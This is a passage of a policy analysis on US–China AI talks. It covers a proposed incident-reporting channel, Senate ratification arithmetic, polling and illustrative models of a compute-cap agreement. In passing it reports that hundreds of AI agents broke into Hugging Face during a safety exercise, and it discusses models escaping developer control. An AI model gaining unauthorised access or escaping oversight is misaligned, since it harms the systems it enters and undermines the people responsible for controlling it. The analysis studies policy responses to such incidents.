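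Bessent also told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". But at least one of the year's best-known attacks came from American models. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. An incident channel will not work if either government assumes that all the dangerous models belong to the other.

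Neither government has offered to slow AI development. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". China's government has aimed since 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its officials say they want to pursue AI safety alongside faster development.

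A government's refusal to slow down unilaterally does not reveal what it wants, because even a government that would prefer mutual restraint, as in an assurance game, may race out of mistrust. Trump's remark about winning suggests something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government would rather race even if its rival slowed down. If Chinese leaders take him literally, they should not expect more trust to change American policy.

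### What do experts expect?

American experts mostly expect small results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He says the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a wider gap might make talks easier. But if China fell far behind, it would have less to offer in return for American restraint.

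Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could lead to more.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who writes for the Chinese business publication Caixin, thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent proposed something similar on 10 November. The Fudan University analysis is more optimistic about the long term and calls the prospects for cooperation "promising".

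There is little good evidence of how people in each country judge the other's intentions. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls, which it did in November. If Chinese officials share this view, they may see American interest in safety as a tactic.

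Interviews from the autumn give a more hopeful picture. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial US–China talks, and the California state senator Jerry McNerney. It concluded that cooperation had become more likely in recent months and that both sides were willing (Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). But the state-run account chose people who already worked on cooperation or supported it. The interviews are better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send before the November session than of what most officials believe.

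### What does an incident channel need at home?

A government has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn another country about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need to hire technical staff to run the communication channel.

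The attack on Hugging Face shows how slowly a warning could reach Beijing. OpenAI's models attacked the site on 11–13 July, but the company didn't realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If that law covered this attack, the deadline would have been 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. A New York law that takes effect in January sets a 72-hour limit, which would have made the deadline 23 July. Under either law, the developer would report to a state government, which would then have to tell Washington before anyone could warn Beijing.

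McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try new arrangements while the federal government moved more slowly. A state can build this kind of reporting system, but under the Constitution it cannot make a treaty with China.

China already has faster deadlines for some incidents. Since November 2025, it has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to report them within four hours. These rules would probably cover an AI attack on a Chinese power company. They might not cover a model that escaped its developer's control without damaging anyone's network, though that is the kind of incident another government would most want early warning of.

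The threshold for notifying the other side is also hard to set. Triolo suggests that governments could report any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would give earlier warning, but it would also produce many more alerts, each of which might reveal something about a company's security. With the higher threshold Chan expects, some alerts would come only after the damage was done.

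Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have much less reason to report their own deliberate attacks, so the channel will probably be most useful for accidents. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, whatever its cause.

The Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about the same problems. According to Yuyuan Tantian, people involved in the talks wanted to define "major risk" first, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not. Consequences for not complying would make the channel more than a hotline, and the United States may resist them. By mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,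 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Many Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, so a person in a third country could run one on their own computers and lose control of it. The developer might never know, and neither government would have anyone to ask. A notification rule based on where a model was built would therefore miss some incidents, and one based on where it was running would leave out most of the world unless other countries joined.

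Companies will also report less if they expect their secrets to leak or their regulators to punish them. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. An alert that explained exactly how an agent had broken into a network could help the other side do the same deliberately.

The two governments will learn little if the channel stays silent. Suppose a serious incident has a one-in-five chance of happening in one country each year, and that a sincere government would report 90% of such incidents and an insincere one 10%. A year without any alerts should lower trust only from 0.4 to about 0.36, because most years would pass without an alert under either kind of government. Both sides would learn more from regular tests of the line and voluntary reports of minor incidents.

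Each government also has to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. The first serious AI alert could come at a similarly tense moment.

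## Could the United States approve and keep an AI agreement?

President Trump did not need a vote in Congress to start the AI dialogue with China or to agree to an incident channel. But to limit how powerful AI systems can be, the government would need legal power over the private companies that own the models and most of the data centres, and a president would probably have to ask Congress for it.

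### Counting the votes

Democrats won nine Republican-held Senate seats in November 2026 and will have a 56–44 majority from January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat supports a treaty, it still needs 11 Republican votes.

Democrats last had a bigger majority at the end of 2010, when they held 58 seats and the Senate approved New START. Thirteen Republicans, almost a third of the party's senators, voted for the treaty. Eleven would be a quarter of the Republicans in the new Senate.

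The president would need at least eleven Republicans, plus another for every Democrat who voted no. According to WPXI's *The Latest*, some new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas. They may not want to defend an agreement that opponents could call a gift to China.

Democrats will also have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The legal routes described earlier would therefore need these votes in the new Congress:

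| Route | Senate votes | House votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | None for the treaty, but a majority for any law or money it requires | 11 senators |
| Statute the president supports | 60 in practice | 218 | 4 senators |
| Statute passed over a veto | 67 | 290 | 11 senators and up to 31 representatives |
| Executive agreement or political commitment | None | None | None |

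Overriding a veto takes as many senators as approving a treaty, so Democrats are unlikely to force a president to accept AI limits he opposes. Congress also can't negotiate with China in his place. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. On 1 December he was friendlier, saying Democrats "want to make deals, and we want to make deals too".

Congress could also create a review procedure that lets an agreement take effect unless Congress objects. Trump's plan to help Saudi Arabia develop civilian nuclear power works this way. According to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, the plan will take effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses vote to stop it, and Trump can veto their resolution. The votes of 34 senators would be enough to uphold his veto and save the agreement, whereas a treaty can need as many as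 67 votes to pass the Senate.

The Saudi deal also suggests how Republicans might treat an AI agreement that Trump had signed. The deal does not require the stricter international inspections that most deals of this kind have included in recent years, yet most Republican senators were expected to support it. John Kennedy of Louisiana was an exception, and called the idea that the Saudis would use the programme peacefully "an adorable thought".

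### What members of Congress want

On 23 September, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at the White House, 17 Democratic senators, out of a caucus of 47, urged him to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for standards for testing, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

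Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a much stricter bill the same day. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity, and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international bans. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in both houses after the election.

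Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, has focused on keeping chips away from China. On 23 September, he said Trump had "negotiated away our export controls" (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). On 10 November, he urged Congress to pass three bipartisan bills that would tighten the controls (IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*). His call followed reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denied the allegation, and investigators had not found that Huang knowingly helped or that any company secrets had leaked.

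Many Republicans agree with Schumer about chips. Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote a bill that would require advanced chips to carry location trackers, and a House committee approved a similar version 42 to 0. Jim Banks of Indiana and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren jointly called for tighter export controls. Republican senators have said less about an agreement with China. Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit and thought it important for the two presidents to work together constructively, but said of the AI race that "it's very important that we continue to lead" (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026)).

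These positions don't fit neatly on one scale from dove to hawk. A senator can want both to slow AI down and to deny China chips. Trump has done roughly the reverse, opposing a slowdown but letting Nvidia sell some chips to China.

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. In Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). These remarks rule out an international regulator more clearly than they rule out a deal between two governments.

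Trump has so far relied on voluntary promises from American AI companies. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document that asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that problems are fixed. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder why the United States would accept enforceable limits in a treaty when it does not impose them on its own companies.

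Democrats plan to propose binding rules when they take over Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Lawmakers have not agreed which of these to pass or whether federal rules should override state ones. Some of these rules would help an agreement with China even if they were passed for other reasons. Incident reporting would supply the information for the warning channel, and independent evaluators could help check shared testing rules.

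### What the public would support

Several polls from autumn 2026 found majorities for slowing AI down or regulating it:

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac, September | 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development |
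| Data for Progress, September | 68% supported the Sanders–Casar plan, including 63% of Republicans |
| Politico, September | 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity |

Support for a complete stop was lower. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Superintelligence drew more opposition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October study in which over half of voters opposed companies building it at all.

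The Data for Progress result, reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, deserves some caution because the pollster is progressive. People who support a pause in a survey may also change their minds after hearing about its downsides.

These polls mostly asked what the United States should do on its own. The Politico poll came closer to asking about an agreement. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to stress staying ahead. But a mutual limit is meant to let both countries slow down without either falling behind. Some people who rejected the trade-off in the poll might accept a mutual limit, but only if they believed China would comply.

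Competing with China may also matter less to voters than politicians assume. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). But Republicans cared more about the competition than Democrats did, and a treaty needs Republican votes.

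### Could Trump be the Nixon of AI?

An AI agreement that Trump signed would probably be easy to get past Republicans. He has resisted limits on AI and calls it a race, so his voters would have little reason to think he had always wanted to slow down. Republican senators would also risk angering him by voting no.

But Trump may not want an agreement. In the earlier worked example, a president who cared too much about the competition refused even a safe treaty. Trump may be similar, because he believes that whoever comes first in the race "wins." He could change his mind after a serious accident, or if China began to catch up and he wanted to preserve an American lead.

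Trump's signature might also reassure senators less than Nixon's did. He wants trade deals with China, so a senator could suspect that he had accepted a weak AI agreement in return for purchases of American crops or minerals. Schumer already accuses him of trading away chip controls. This suspicion would matter because 34 of the 56 Democrats could block a treaty on their own.

Democrats who want to limit AI might vote for a weak agreement, as the doves did with SORT in 2003. They might think Trump would never offer a better one. Others may not want to give him a success before the 2028 election.

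A Democratic president elected in 2028 might want an agreement more, but would probably have to concede more to get it approved. The 2028 elections will also change the Senate, so today's count of 11 Republicans may no longer apply.

### Who could vouch for a Democrat's agreement?

Two Republicans, Banks and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, could plausibly help by endorsing an agreement. Neither has offered to support an AI treaty, so this is an inference from their records. Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee until January, agreed to put Cotton's chip-tracking bill into the annual defence bill, and Banks has publicly opposed chip sales that Trump's officials approved. If either said that inspections would catch Chinese cheating, other Republicans would have some reason to believe it.

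The extra concessions that such endorsers might demand, the ratification premium, would probably include some of these:

| Possible concession | Whom it might persuade | Likely effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Location trackers on American chips | Senators worried about smuggling | Fairly small, and the trackers could help verify a compute cap |
| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Senators who want to keep China behind | Large, and possibly enough to make China refuse the agreement |
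| More spending on cyber defence and on military AI that the cap allows | Senators worried about military strength | Some alarm, depending on the weapons |
| A federal law that overrides state AI rules | Companies and senators who dislike differing state rules | Little or none |

The table suggests a problem that Carter and Obama did not have, though this is another inference. Both presidents promised senators weapons spending, and Moscow apparently did not object. Many senators of both parties already want tighter chip controls, which would hurt China directly. A president who promised those controls to win Senate votes could therefore lose China's support for the agreement.

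Chip trackers look like the best concession on the list. Cotton's bill would also require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, which is close to the information inspectors would need to keep a register. The trackers would solve only part of the problem, because they would not cover chips made in China and China might not trust American trackers.

A law overriding state rules could win some votes but could lose those of Democrats who want to keep the rules. Like the bridge in the earlier example, it would also be poor evidence that the agreement was safe.

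### What is different about private technology

Governments own their missiles, so they can destroy them without anyone's permission. An AI agreement would bind companies that expect to make a lot of money from the technology, which changes the politics in several ways.

One change concerns the president's motives. In the missile model, a dove likes arms cuts partly because they free money for other uses. A compute cap would free little public money and might cost American companies a lot of revenue. Suppose that this loss lowers a president's payoff by 0.02. Using the earlier invented numbers, with *g* as the measure of how much a president cares about the competition, the agreement changes each president's payoff as follows:

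| President | If China complies | If China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.4) who ignores companies' losses | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.4) who counts them | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hawk (*g* = 0.9) who counts them | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The dove who ignores the companies' losses would sign even if he knew that China would cheat, so senators can't learn from his signature whether China will comply. The dove who weighs those losses would sign only if he expected China to comply, which makes him easier to believe. The hawk who weighs them would refuse even a safe agreement. So a Democrat with a reputation for taking business seriously might find it easier to win approval than one who wants to stop AI whatever China does.

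Sanders's bill, for instance, would pause advanced AI in the United States without waiting for China, so his support for a treaty would be little evidence of whether China would keep it. But a senator who also counts the companies' losses will be harder to persuade. In this example, a pivotal senator who gained only 0.01 from a safe missile treaty would oppose a safe compute cap.

Senators judging a missile treaty could get expert advice from the Joint Chiefs, who had their own interests but did not sell missiles. By contrast, much of the best knowledge about advanced AI is inside the companies that a cap would restrict. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

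A company's endorsement could still be informative if the company had something to lose. Casar said that some people in the technology industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If a company that opposed a one-sided pause later supported a cap with inspections in China, that would probably be because it thought the inspections would work. But a leading developer might also support a cap because it would stop smaller American competitors from catching up, so senators would have to consider which American companies would benefit.

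Companies already lobby on related laws. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence bill. It argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology was harmful. Other industry groups opposed the chip bills too, although Anthropic did not join them. Many of the same companies would probably resist inspections for a compute cap, because inspections would involve much more control than chip trackers.

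Several AI executives said in the autumn that governments should help supervise the technology, but the Associated Press found it unclear how much oversight they would accept. Nvidia would have particular reason to worry about a cap, because its customers might then need fewer chips.

Private ownership would also involve the courts. Unlike the members of Congress who sued over the ABM Treaty, a company that had to cancel a training run could easily show a specific injury. If a president imposed a cap without authority from Congress, the company could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no law allowed it.

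### One compute cap by three routes

Suppose Trump and Xi sign a five-year agreement on 1 June 2027 that limits any training run to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Each country may inspect the other's large data centres, and either may leave with four months' notice, as in Finke's proposal.

A higher cap would be easier for inspectors to check. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could do the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the Sanders–Casar bill in about 29 days. Breaking the higher cap would take the same 10,000 chips almost eight years, or a million chips about a month. Inspectors would be much more likely to detect that, but the violation would also produce a more powerful system.

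If the agreement were a treaty, it would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. New START took more than eight months from signature to approval. At that pace, the Senate would vote on the compute cap in February 2028, early in a presidential election year. Even if 67 senators voted for it, Congress would still have to pass a law ordering companies to obey the cap and admit inspectors, because the treaty alone would probably not give officials that power.

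A statute alone would be simpler. One law could approve the agreement, limit American companies and pay for the inspections. With Trump's support, it would need four Republican votes in the Senate if the Democrats stayed united. It could also take effect before the election campaign became too intense.

A political commitment could begin the day the two leaders announced it. Trump could ask the six companies in the White House accord to promise to respect the cap. But he would have trouble forcing an unwilling company to comply, and Chinese inspectors could not enter a private data centre without the owner's permission. Existing laws might give him some authority. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. However, a reporting requirement is much weaker than a limit, and Trump revoked Biden's order on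 his first day back in office.

A binding executive agreement would not solve this problem. The president's lawyers might argue that the 1961 arms control law does not apply, because computers in a private data centre are not weapons. Even if they were right, the president would have promised China something he might lack the power to deliver.

A new president will take office on 20 January 2029, since Trump cannot run again. This is how that president could end each version:

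| Form | Earliest end of the promise to China | What happens to American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 20 May 2029, after four months' notice | The law carrying out the treaty stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless it says otherwise |
| Statute | 20 May 2029, after the same notice | The limit stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless the law says otherwise |
| Political commitment | 20 January 2029 | They are free at once, apart from any promises of their own |

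The domestic law raises a problem that missile treaties did not. If the law stayed in force after the agreement ended, American companies would have to obey a cap that no longer applied to Chinese ones. Keeping it in force would make the American promise more credible, since a new president would gain little by leaving the agreement unless Congress also repealed the law. But Congress is unlikely to accept the risk to American companies, and would more probably write a law that expired with the agreement, which would again let the president end both alone.

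Before signing, China would have to estimate the chance that the United States would keep the agreement. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that Trump is sincere and a 50% chance that each party wins the presidency in 2028. Suppose it also thinks that a Republican would be 95% likely to keep Trump's agreement, and that a Democrat would be 80% likely to keep it if it were a treaty, 70% if it were a statute and 30% if it were a political commitment.

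| Form | Chance of surviving the election | Chance that Trump is sincere and it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 88% | 79% |
| Statute | 83% | 74% |
| Political commitment | 63% | 56% |

Under the thresholds from the first worked example, China should accept the treaty or the statute even without early warning of cheating, since both are above the two-thirds threshold. It should accept the political commitment only with early warning, which lowers the threshold to one-half. The political commitment therefore depends most on verification, which would also be hardest to provide because this form gives inspectors the least legal power.

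These numbers are invented. The assumed chance that a Democrat would drop a political commitment may be too high, because many Democrats want an AI agreement and all five of the commitments compared earlier ended under Republican presidents. If a Democrat were 80% likely to keep Trump's political commitment, that commitment would be as durable as the treaty. An agreement that a Democrat signed in 2029 might be in more danger after the 2032 election than one that Trump signed in 2027 would be after the 2028 election. A Chinese leader who wants a lasting agreement therefore has some reason to try Trump first, although Trump is harder to interest in one.

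The end date could also cause trouble. A five-year agreement that began in June 2027 would expire in June 2032, about five months before a presidential election. If renewal required a new vote, senators would have to decide during a campaign whether to extend limits on American companies. A six-year term would move the decision to 2033, when the president would be newly elected and might still have several years to keep the promise.
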